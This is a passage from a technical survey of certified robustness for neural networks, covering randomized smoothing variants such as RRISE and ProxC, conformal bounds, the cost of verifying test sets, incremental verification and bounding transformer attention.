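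The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The first four rows use the same public classifier with a diffusion denoiser, and the last adds further training of the classifier.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 4.89 |
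| Chosen per input | 68.34 | 41.28 | 29.01 | 12.73 | 3.54 |
| Chosen per input, classifier adapted | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 6.65 |

Sun and colleagues describe this performance as strong at both small and large radii, and it beats the previous method for choosing noise per input by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5. But plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 has higher certified accuracy at each of the first four radii in the table, even without the further training. For someone who knows which radius they need, a single σ chosen for that radius is therefore the better option. Choosing σ per input makes more sense if one model has to give useful certificates across a wide range of radii, though it takes about 60% longer (22.58 seconds per picture compared with 14.07).

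### Weak guarantees for ℓ∞

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, and the ℓ∞ radius this covers is smaller by a factor of √n, where n is the number of input values. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, √n is about 388, so the ℓ2 radius of 1.91 from a unanimous vote covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0049, or about 1.3/255.

More noise doesn't solve the problem. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on such a picture requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be at least 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would obscure nearly all of the picture. A better formula can't help either, because the ℓ2 ball is already the largest region that the votes alone can certify under Gaussian noise. Other noise distributions may not help, since Avrim Blum and colleagues argued in 2020 that random smoothing might be unable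 to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Suppose someone enlarges a picture four times in each direction, so that every pixel becomes 16 identical ones. Averaging each group of 16 reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can both be four times as large for the same accuracy. But √n also grows by a factor of four, which leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. Higher resolution therefore needn't weaken the ℓ∞ guarantee, but it doesn't strengthen it either.

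### The case against average radius

Many papers on smoothing summarise a model by its average certified radius over the test set, counting a wrong or uncertified picture as 0. This average can be very high for a useless model. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" gets unanimous votes whatever the noise, so with 100,000 votes each real cat gets a radius of 3.81σ. A tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures are cats, so the average is 0.381σ. With σ = 10, the average is 3.81, twice the most that any classifier can reach with σ = 0.5.

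Real models don't behave like this, but the average still favours easy pictures. With σ = 0.5, raising a picture's vote from 99.9% to 100% increases its radius from about 1.50 to 1.91. A picture that goes from no certificate to an 80% vote gains about as much, 0.41. Both gains count equally in the average, even though the first picture was already safe against any change up to 1.5 and the second had no guarantee. Training for a high average can therefore produce a model that does poorly on hard pictures.

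The number of votes also limits the certified radius, which can't exceed 1.35 with 2,000 votes at this noise level. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii, as in the tables above, avoids the first two problems and makes the third easy to see.

### Stopping the vote early

A fixed 100,000 votes is often far more than necessary. Certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5 requires a lower limit of at least 0.841 on the vote share, and 40 votes are enough to reach it if they all agree.

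Computing a Clopper–Pearson limit after every vote and stopping as soon as it is high enough would be wrong, because each limit has its own 0.1% chance of being too high, and over 1,000 checks these chances could add up to 100%. A confidence sequence is a series of limits that are all valid at once with a stated probability, so the program can check after every vote and stop at any time. Václav Voráček applied such sequences to smoothing in 2024.

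In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, this reduced the time per picture from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points at the five radii they tested. Savings depend on the stopping rule, though. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, based an early-stopping method on Voráček's work, and it still used 7,281 of 10,000 votes on average.

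Early stopping has two small drawbacks. After any given number of votes, its confidence limits are somewhat looser than a single Clopper–Pearson limit, and stopping at the target radius leaves it unknown whether a larger radius could have been certified. But the guarantee still holds for each certified input, which makes early stopping the safest way to save time.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues go further and replace the noisy copies with a calculation. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, works in four steps:

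1. Run the network once on the original picture, and compute how its internal features change with each input value.
2. Treat the network as linear around the picture. Gaussian noise on the input then produces approximately Gaussian noise on the class scores, with a spread that a formula gives.
3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that add up to 1.
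4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the top class wins, and put the Clopper–Pearson limit into the usual radius formula.

Sampling from a Dirichlet distribution cut the time per picture from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. Lin and colleagues also report much higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, with 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 for a network not trained on noise.

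There are good reasons to doubt that Lin and colleagues' results are formal guarantees, as they describe them. The theorem requires a lower limit on how often the real network picks the top class under noise. Their Clopper–Pearson limit is based on samples from the Dirichlet distribution, so it accounts for sampling error but not for the difference between that distribution and the network. They bound the error of step 3, assuming that the class scores vary little, but give no such bound for step 2, which assumes that the noise is small. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of about 28, far longer than any radius in their table.

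The paper's comparison also suggests that the approximation is poor. A network trained without noise had 8.4% accuracy when it was smoothed in the standard way, by a vote over real noisy copies. The paper reports 85.4% for its own method, so that figure can't describe the same vote. The method's figures don't plausibly describe the unsmoothed network either, since Carlini and colleagues note that ordinary classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Until someone bounds the whole approximation error, the radii from this method are estimates rather than certificates.

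### RRISE and its learned surrogate

RRISE also needs only one network run per input, but it measures its own error. Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean picture the vote shares that smoothing would produce. They first run ordinary smoothing on the training pictures to get the target vote shares, then retrain only the last part of a copy of the base network.

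The surrogate's predictions can be too high, so RRISE subtracts a safety offset found by conformal calibration, which relies on ranks. Suppose 99 measurements and one new measurement come from the same source in random order. The new one is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the other 99 is at most 5%.

In RRISE the measurements are overestimates. For each picture in a separate calibration set, the program subtracts the Clopper–Pearson limit for the surrogate's chosen class from the surrogate's predicted share. It sorts the differences and takes one near the top of the list as the offset d. For a new picture with a predicted share q, the radius is:

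radius = σΦ⁻¹(q − d)

If σ is 0.25, d is 0.08 and the surrogate predicts a share q of 0.95, then q − d is 0.87 and the radius is about 0.28. If the surrogate predicts 0.55 instead, q − d is 0.47, which is below 1/2, so the picture gets no certificate.

The results are close to those of real voting. On CIFAR-10, RRISE gave 70.26% of pictures a correct label and a positive radius, compared with 70.88% for smoothing with 10,000 votes. The largest gap across four datasets was 0.84 percentage points. However, Park and colleagues set the permitted error rate to 25% for both methods, whereas most work on smoothing uses 0.1%. A lower rate would require a larger offset and so give smaller radii.

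The 0.1% error rate in ordinary smoothing applies to each picture, however unusual. But most of RRISE's 25% error rate comes from the calibration, so its guarantee holds only on average over pictures like those in the calibration set.

The calibration argument also doesn't cover inputs that an attacker has altered, because it requires new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration set. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can look for a change to the input that makes the surrogate predict a high vote share for the wrong class. The smoothed classifier would resist that change, but RRISE no longer runs it.

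Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so RRISE uses less in total than taking 10,000 votes per picture only after 50,000 to 100,000 pictures. On CIFAR-10, the break-even point against methods that adapt the number of votes was around 200,000 pictures.

### ProxC: one network run for the certification step

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, designed their calibration to allow for altered inputs. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a test that takes little compute. It adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the input if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold. ProxC guarantees that at most a share α (typically 5%) of future inputs will be false approvals, where an attacker has changed the prediction and the test approves the input anyway.

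To set the threshold, the program needs a few hundred unlabelled pictures:

1. Run ordinary smoothing on each calibration picture to find out which ones it certifies at the chosen radius. Approving one of these can't be a false approval.
2. Add noise once to every picture and record the network's score for the predicted class.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the uncertified pictures that pass the test make up a small enough share of the total.

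The limit in step 3 has to be stricter than α, because an attacker can also alter an input to make approval more likely. The test uses Gaussian noise, so the argument behind the smoothing theorem shows how much more likely approval can become. For a radius r, the limit is:

permitted share = Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ )

With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%. The formula for the share also adds one imaginary failure, so at most 12 uncertified pictures may pass in a calibration set of 500.

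For the main ImageNet experiment, Zargarbashi and colleagues used a ResNet-50 network trained on noisy pictures, with σ = 0.5. They compared ProxC with smoothing that used 2,000 noisy copies of each picture, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The evaluation covered 2,048 pictures, with calibration sets of 200 to 500. The table gives the share of pictures that each method certified or approved, whether or not the label was correct. The permitted shares were calculated from the formula.

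| ℓ2 radius | Certified by smoothing | Approved by ProxC | Permitted share | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.7% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.6% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.41% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | None reported | 0.08% | – |

If only correctly labelled pictures count, the figures at radius 0.14 are 56.08% for smoothing and 48.53% for ProxC.

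ProxC falls behind quickly as the radius grows because the permitted share shrinks. At radius 0.75 the share is 0.08%, but with 500 calibration pictures the imaginary failure alone makes up 0.2%, so the program has to reject every picture. A variant called ProxC-H avoids this by running the network on up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration picture. On a larger network with a diffusion denoiser, ProxC-H approved 38.9% of pictures at radius 0.75, while smoothing certified 59.8%.

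ProxC needs one network run for certification instead of 1,950, but it still chooses the label by a vote among 50 noisy copies. The total is therefore 51 runs instead of 2,000, about 39 times fewer. Another variant, ProxC-A, takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy copy, so it needs only one run in total, but its guarantee covers a prediction that can change at random from one run to the next.

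ProxC can also act as a filter, so that only the pictures it rejects need full smoothing. At radius 0.14, this took an average of 829 runs per picture and approved 72.35% of pictures, 2.29 percentage points more than smoothing alone. The extra pictures passed ProxC's test but have no certificate, so they aren't a gain in robustness.

ProxC's guarantee is marginal too. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the error can exceed α for rare classes, and that the guarantee no longer holds if ordinary inputs differ from the calibration set. The 5% limit applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs. Since ProxC approved only 56% of inputs, as many as 9% of the approved pictures could be false approvals without breaking the guarantee. The limit holds on average over calibration sets, so the error with a particular set can exceed it. In one test at radius 0, the measured error was 5.79%.

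Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC to audit large datasets, monitor robustness or decide which inputs need the full certificate. A known error rate may be enough for those purposes. ProxC is a poor fit where a single wrong answer would do serious harm, because it gives no guarantee for any individual input it approves.

### Conformal bounds on a network's outputs

Conformal calibration can also bound a network's outputs directly. For a single picture, the program draws random changes from a chosen distribution within the ball, runs the network on each altered picture and measures how far the outputs move. The largest movement it observes then serves as a limit for new random changes. If it draws m changes, the limit covers at least a share 1 − e of all changes with a confidence of at least:

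1 − (1 − e)^m

For example, 688 random changes are enough to cover 99% of the distribution with 99.9% confidence, whatever the network.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* applies this to segmentation networks, which produce a score for every class at every pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the lower limit for its original class is above the upper limit for every other class. The simplest version gives every score its own interval, but there are so many scores that intervals covering all of them at once become very loose.

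The improved version first runs the network on one set of altered pictures and builds the smallest convex shape that contains all the outputs. It then runs the network on a second set and moves any output that falls outside the shape back into it. The conformal limit now applies only to the size of these corrections, which are usually much smaller than the outputs. Enlarging the shape by that limit gives the final bound. An earlier version trained a small ReLU network for the same purpose, but it ran out of memory when the changes affected the whole picture.

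*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines sampling with bound propagation. The program estimates each hidden neuron's range from random inputs, which usually gives a narrower range than a guaranteed calculation. It uses these estimates to set the upper and lower lines for each ReLU, then propagates the lines as CROWN does. The final limits hold for at least a stated share of the ball, with a stated confidence.

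Neither method protects against an attacker, who can choose from the 1% of random changes that the limit leaves out. Small deliberate changes can do far more harm than heavy random noise, as in the 2013 experiment on handwritten digits. Smoothing also draws random noise, but its theorem covers every change within the radius. Conformal output bounds suit random disturbances such as sensor noise, provided that the chosen distribution matches the real one.

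A different use of conformal calibration does account for attacks. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%, as long as nobody has altered the inputs. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calculates how far that probability can fall under attacks of every radius at once. The built-in bound of Lipschitz networks makes this calculation efficient. The result is still an average over inputs, but it holds for the worst change to each input within a given radius.

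## Certifying a large test set: precision against cost

Certified accuracy on a test set is the result of thousands of separate certification problems, and a few hard ones can take most of the computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, 10,000 pictures could keep one machine busy for 116 days. It therefore pays to try the cheapest methods first:

1. Run the network on the unaltered pictures and set aside the ones it misclassifies. They can't count towards certified accuracy.
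2. Attack the rest, for example with PGD. Every counterexample settles a picture.
3. Compute cheap bounds, such as intervals or α-CROWN, for the pictures that survive the attack.
4. Run a complete verifier on whatever remains, with a time limit per picture.

The figures below are invented, but they show where the time goes.

| Stage | Pictures | Time per picture | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
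| Ordinary run | 10,000 | Milliseconds | 2,000 misclassified | Under a minute |
| Attack | 8,000 | 1 s | 1,000 broken | 2.2 hours |
| α-CROWN | 7,000 | 2 s | 5,000 certified | 3.9 hours |
| Complete verifier | 2,000 | Up to 300 s | 1,100 certified, 300 broken, 600 unsettled | At most 167 hours |

The resulting certified accuracy is 61%, with another 6% of pictures unsettled. The last stage handles a fifth of the pictures but can take more than 95% of the time.

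Stages 2 and 3 can run in either order without affecting the result, because no image can have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample. For a network with certified training, it makes sense to start with interval bounds, which De Palma describes as requiring the least computation. They may certify most of the images with far less computation than an attack with many restarts would need.

The time limit can also rise in rounds, for example 10, 100 and then 1,000 seconds. Even if the verifier restarts each time, a picture that reaches the last round has used only 110 extra seconds. Each round ends with a valid result for the whole test set, and the number of newly settled pictures gives some idea of whether another round is worthwhile. Repeating a randomized-smoothing vote until it succeeds would not be valid, because every new vote has its own chance of producing a false certificate.

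### What a limit of 1,000 seconds leaves open

The data behind the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark show how much a verifier can leave unsettled, even on networks meant to be easy to certify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with an interval loss, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each. Ladner and colleagues report the first three columns of results below, and the last two are calculated from them.

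| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy | Time spent on timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% | 183 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% | 398 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% | 37 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% | 37 hours |
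| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% | 66 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% | 111 hours |

Of the 60,000 problems, 2,994 timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about 830 hours of running time, or nearly five weeks on one machine, and produced no answers.

The wide CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 is between 60.28% and 74.61%. It would reach the upper figure only if the network were robust on every picture that timed out. The narrower network has a higher certified accuracy, but its range of 66.04% to 72.62% lies inside the wide network's range, so these results don't show which network is more robust. Someone who reported only certified accuracy would conclude that widening the network had lowered its robust accuracy by almost six points, when it may just have made the network harder to verify.

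Widening more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. A likely reason is that training for a large radius keeps the network's intervals narrow, which leaves fewer unstable neurons for the verifier to split.

Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, since a better network is of limited use if proving that it is better takes too much computation. A second verifier might settle some of the unresolved pictures, as König's comparison of tools suggests, and a stronger attack might find adversarial examples for others. Until then, the timeouts belong in the results as a separate number. The time limit and the hardware belong there too, because a faster machine can prove more in 1,000 seconds.

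### Certifying a random sample

Another way to save time is to certify a random sample of the test set. If a share p of n randomly chosen pictures gets a certificate, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 pictures and a certified accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24/1,000), or about 3 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

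| Pictures | Margin of error at 60% | Longest possible running time at 1,000 s each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 28 hours |
| 500 | ±4.3 points | 139 hours |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 278 hours |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 2,778 hours |

Certifying all 10,000 pictures in the test set gives the certified accuracy on those pictures with no sampling error. As an estimate for all pictures of the same kind, that figure still has a margin of about one percentage point.

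Timeouts and sampling error are separate sources of uncertainty, and a report has to allow for both. On 1,000 random pictures, the wide CIFAR-10 network would have about 603 certificates and 143 timeouts. Subtracting the margin of error from the lower bound and adding it to the upper bound gives a range of roughly 57% to 77%, compared with 60% to 75% for the full test set. The timeouts would take about 40 hours instead of 398. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the timeouts, so spare computing time is probably better used on a longer time limit for the same 1,000 pictures than on more pictures.

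A sample of 1,000 images is too small to rank methods that differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, as most recent certified-training methods do. The sample also has to be random, so taking the first 1,000 images works only if their order in the file is unrelated to their difficulty.

### How errors add up in randomized smoothing

Smoothing has no timeouts, and its running time is easy to predict because every picture gets the same number of votes, but it is slow. Cohen and colleagues measured 110 seconds per picture, from which Park and colleagues calculate that the full ImageNet test of 50,000 pictures would need more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A random sample of 500 would need about 15. Stopping each vote early made certification about five times as fast in Lin and colleagues' ImageNet comparison. With that speedup, the full test would take roughly 300 GPU-hours.

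The savings can be much smaller. In Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a method that uses a small pilot vote to decide how many votes each picture needs still used an average of 5,883 votes per picture, out of 10,000. Their faster alternative, RRISE, does not suit a single test run, because its preparation takes more time than it saves until at least 50,000 pictures have been processed.

At the usual error rate of 0.1% per picture, a test of 50,000 pictures allows up to 50 false certificates on average. These could raise the certified accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the margin of error for most samples. The errors matter more to someone who relies on every certificate being correct. If they are independent and occur at the full permitted rate, a test of 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of producing at least one false certificate.

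The remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of pictures. If each of 50,000 pictures has an error rate of 0.001/50,000, or two in 100 million, the chance that at least one certificate is false is at most 0.1%. This holds even if the errors are not independent. Zargarbashi and colleagues divide the error this way across the calibration pictures in ProxC-H.

The stricter error rate reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 unanimous votes and noise of σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 1.91 to 1.79. When 80% of the votes agree, it stays at 0.41 to two decimal places. Dividing the error is therefore worthwhile whenever the individual certificates matter. The 25% error rate in Park and colleagues' main comparison would allow up to 2,500 false certificates in a test of 10,000 pictures.

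Another advantage of smoothing on large test sets is that one run is enough to report certified accuracy at every radius, because a single vote gives a radius for each picture. A Lipschitz network's margins also give a radius for each picture. A verifier normally checks only one radius at a time, so a table with five radii can take five runs per picture.

### Comparing methods on ImageNet

Researchers have tested several methods on ImageNet at almost the same ℓ2 radius, 0.14 or 36/255 (0.141). The results for smoothing and ProxC come from Zargarbashi and colleagues, and those for the three Lipschitz networks from Hu and colleagues.

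| Method | Network | Certified accuracy | Network runs per picture | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | ResNet-50 | 56.08% | 2,000 | For each picture, with a small chance of error |
| ProxC | ResNet-50 | 48.53% | 51 | On average, with up to 5% false approvals |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion parameters | 41.2% | 1 | For each picture, deterministic |
| BRONet, extra training data | 86 million parameters | 40.7% | 1 | For each picture, deterministic |
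| LiResNet | 51 million parameters | 35.0% | 1 | For each picture, deterministic |

Certified accuracy falls as the number of runs falls, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Smoothing and ProxC use the same network, so the 7.5-point difference between them is a fair measure of how much certified accuracy ProxC loses. ProxC also gives no guarantee for individual pictures. The Lipschitz networks have different architectures and training, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with ProxC.

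Ordinary accuracy accounts for little of the gap between smoothing and LipNeXt. The smoothed ResNet-50 classifies 60.0% of pictures correctly with a certificate of any size, and LipNeXt classifies 57.0% correctly. Requiring a certified radius of 0.14 lowers the smoothed model's score by about four points and LipNeXt's by almost 16.

A better smoothing result also exists. Carlini and colleagues added a diffusion denoiser and certified 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, and a certificate for 0.5 also covers 0.14.

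Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,048 images, which gives a margin of sampling error of about two points. That is small compared with the 15-point gap between smoothing and LipNeXt, but larger than the half-point gap between LipNeXt and BRONet.

The number of runs is only a rough guide to the computation needed, because one run of a network with two billion parameters takes far more computation than one run of ResNet-50. ProxC also needs calibration, which takes a million runs to certify 500 pictures by smoothing. Testing 2,048 pictures with ProxC therefore takes about 1.1 million runs in total, compared with 4.1 million for smoothing. For a test of that size, ProxC reduces the number of runs by a factor of about four, rather than the 39 it would be without calibration, and the factor grows with the number of pictures.

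I would not give speed much weight in a one-off evaluation. Randomized smoothing takes a lot of computation, but the amount is known in advance, and certifying only a random sample of the test set makes it manageable.

A system that must certify every input during use does not have that option, so needing only one run per picture may matter more than 15 percentage points of certified accuracy.

### What verifiers can prove about VGG-16

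None of the ImageNet results above come from a verifier that analyses an existing network. The closest equivalent is the competition's VGG-16 benchmark. Its network has 138 million parameters and combines convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area. Stanley Bak's 18 properties range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528. That total is 224 × 224 × 3, so "pixel" here seems to mean one colour value.

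According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. No other tool proved any, and no tool found a counterexample. The competition limits each benchmark to six hours, an average of 20 minutes per property.

Properties that let only a few input values change are much easier to verify than the size of the network suggests. VGG-16's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, but each one depends on an area of only 3 by 3 pixels. Changing one colour value can therefore affect at most 9 positions in each of the layer's 64 channels, or 576 neurons, and the outputs of the rest stay fixed. In the second layer, the change can reach 25 positions per channel, or 1,600 neurons. The affected area keeps growing, but the verifier starts with very little uncertainty.

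If every input value can change, all 3.2 million neurons in the first layer can vary, and the errors in the bounds build up through the whole network. Proofs are then realistic only for very small changes. The benchmark shows that verifiers can process a network of this size. But its 18 properties were hand-picked and let different sets of pixels change, so they don't give a certified accuracy or show how VGG-16 would compare with LipNeXt at a radius of 36/255.

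### Reusing work after a model update

A certificate applies to one set of weights. If a developer retrains the model or rounds its weights to save memory, every picture needs a new certificate, unless the old one allowed for such changes. NNV, for example, can produce certificates that allow for small weight changes. Incremental verification is meant to avoid repeating all the work.

Counterexamples found for an earlier network are the easiest results to reuse. Running the new network once on each shows which ones it still misclassifies, and the test images they were made from need no further analysis.

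When a network's weights change, a verifier can reuse work from its search on the old network. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a program that keeps the tree of cases from the previous search. If the old network had a counterexample, the program first looks for a new one in the same case, with the same neurons on and off. If the property held for the old network, the program tries to prove each of the tree's final cases for the new weights.

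The earlier two-neuron network shows how this saves time. Its margin was 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, and the verifier computed five bounds before it had settled all three final cases. Suppose an update changes the margin to 2.4 − 1.05h₁ − h₂. The verifier can start with the same three cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Old lower bound | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | 0.5 | 0.4 |
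| On | Off | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| On | On | 0.5 | 0.3 |

All three new bounds are positive, so certifying the updated network takes three calculations instead of five. The old tree is used only to choose where to split, and the proof depends entirely on the new bounds. After a larger update, some cases might need further splits, or the old splits might be poor choices. According to the 2023 paper, the benefit should therefore depend on the size of the change.

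A verifier can't reuse everything it has learned about a network after the network is updated. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast on series of related problems by reusing conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that can't occur in a counterexample. However, its proof of soundness requires all the problems to concern the same network. If neurons 3 and 8 could not both be on in a counterexample before the update, they might be afterwards, so the stored conflicts must be discarded when the weights change.

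Templates are another form of reuse. A template is a set of ranges for the neurons in one hidden layer, together with a proof that any values within those ranges lead to the right output. When a new problem's ranges at that layer fit inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. The proof remains valid if an update to the network changes only the layers before the template. If later layers change, the verifier has to prove the template again, but a few templates may serve hundreds of problems.

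Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, note that earlier work had used templates successfully on the same network and on versions with rounded weights. They then studied when templates save time at all, using many related problems about the same picture, such as different choices of pixels that an attacker may change. Their model of the gain is:

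speed-up = 1 / (1 + creation cost + lookup cost − share matched × share of layers skipped)

Suppose creating the templates takes 8% of the time needed for ordinary verification, checking them takes another 4%, and each match skips five of seven layers. If 60% of the problems match a template, verification is about 1.45 times as fast as without templates. If only 10% match, it takes about 5% longer.

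Whether problems match depends largely on their unstable neurons. A template that covers several problems must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of them. If each problem has different unstable neurons, the template becomes too imprecise to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that the match rate varied widely across networks, training methods and types of problem.

The tool FastCert first tests a small sample of problems, then decides which layers, if any, should have templates. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method, saving seven hours in total. This modest gain comes partly from not using templates where they would slow the verifier down.

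The sampling methods have a similar problem. RRISE's second network learns the votes of one classifier, so it must be prepared and calibrated again whenever that classifier is updated. A Lipschitz network needs only one run per picture for a new certificate, so there is almost no computation to save.

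## Transformers and language models

Language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers, and verifiers can prove far less about transformers than about ReLU networks. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and square patches in a picture. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through layers that mix information between tokens. This mixing step, called attention, is the hardest part to bound.

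Three linear layers turn each embedding into a query, a key and a value. To update one token, attention then does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token j, number by number, and adds up the products. Up to a constant factor, this gives a score sⱼ.
2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
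3. It outputs the weighted average of the values, Σ wⱼvⱼ.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

In a linear layer, a verifier multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight. In the first and third steps of attention, both factors depend on the input. Suppose x lies between 1 and 3, and y between 2 and 4. Neither (x − 1)(y − 2) nor (3 − x)(4 − y) can be negative, and multiplying them out gives two linear lower bounds:

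xy ≥ 2x + y − 2

xy ≥ 4x + 3y − 12

At the midpoint (2, 3), the product is 6, but both bounds give 5, an error of 1. Doubling the width of both ranges quadruples this error, and a score that sums 64 products can contain 64 such errors.

The choice of bound matters as much as it does for ReLU. For example, the margin xy − 3x − 2y + 7.5 has a true minimum of 0.5, but either bound on its own gives −1.5. The average of the two bounds is also valid, and using it makes the x and y terms cancel, so the minimum is exactly 0.5. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mixes existing bounds in adjustable proportions. A second version takes adjustable tangents to quadratic bounds on the product. Both versions verified many cases that existing methods could not. Researchers had regarded one of those methods as optimal because it keeps the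 average gap small, but that evidently doesn't guarantee the best final margin.

A ReLU can also combine the two bounds, because the larger equals 2x + y − 2 + ReLU(2x + 2y − 10). The verifier can then use its existing methods for ReLUs, such as optimised slopes and splitting. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses ReLU-based bounds to make transformer verification more precise.

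### Softmax and the missing Lipschitz constant

Softmax weights always add up to 1, but bounding each weight with a separate interval ignores this constraint. Suppose three tokens have the fixed values 1, 2 and 6, and each score can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each weight can then reach 0.576. Using this maximum for all three weights gives an upper limit of 0.576 × (1 + 2 + 6), or 5.19, on the weighted sum, although the weights would then total 1.73.

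The exact maximum is easy to find here. Raising one token's score pulls the average towards that token's value, so at the maximum the high-valued tokens have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. That leaves two cases to check. Raising only the score of the token with value 6 gives 4.09, and raising the score of the token with value 2 as well gives 3.53. With n tokens there are n − 1 cases instead of 2ⁿ. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) applies exact softmax optimisation to transformer verification. In a real layer, though, the values vary too, so an exact answer for softmax alone doesn't give an exact answer for the whole layer.

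Ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs, so certification can't be simplified just by building one in. In a simple example, two tokens have single-number embeddings, a and b, and each embedding serves as its own query, key and value. At a = 0, the first token's output changes by 0.5 + b²/4 per unit of change in a. This rate is 1.5 for b = 2 and 2,500.5 for b = 100, so no constant covers every b. If the embeddings have a limited range, a constant exists, but it grows with the square of that range.

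Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, also makes certification harder. It divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation, so a small change has a large effect when that deviation is close to zero.

### The size that verifiers can handle

The vision-transformer benchmark in the 2026 verification competition has two networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters for CIFAR-10 images. Ladner and colleagues report that its designers made the networks easier to verify by using few layers and attention heads and by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a linear function after training.

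| Network | Layers | Heads per layer | Patches per picture | Training radius | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2/255 | 59.78% |
| Adversarial training with a small interval loss | 3 | 3 | 16 | 1/255 | 62.21% |

The benchmark tests robustness within an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, using 100 pictures per network and allowing 100 seconds per picture. Its designers left out every picture that a simple CROWN-like method could certify or that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts. Of the remaining 200 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. ACT reported proofs of all 200, but these remain unconfirmed, and the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks.

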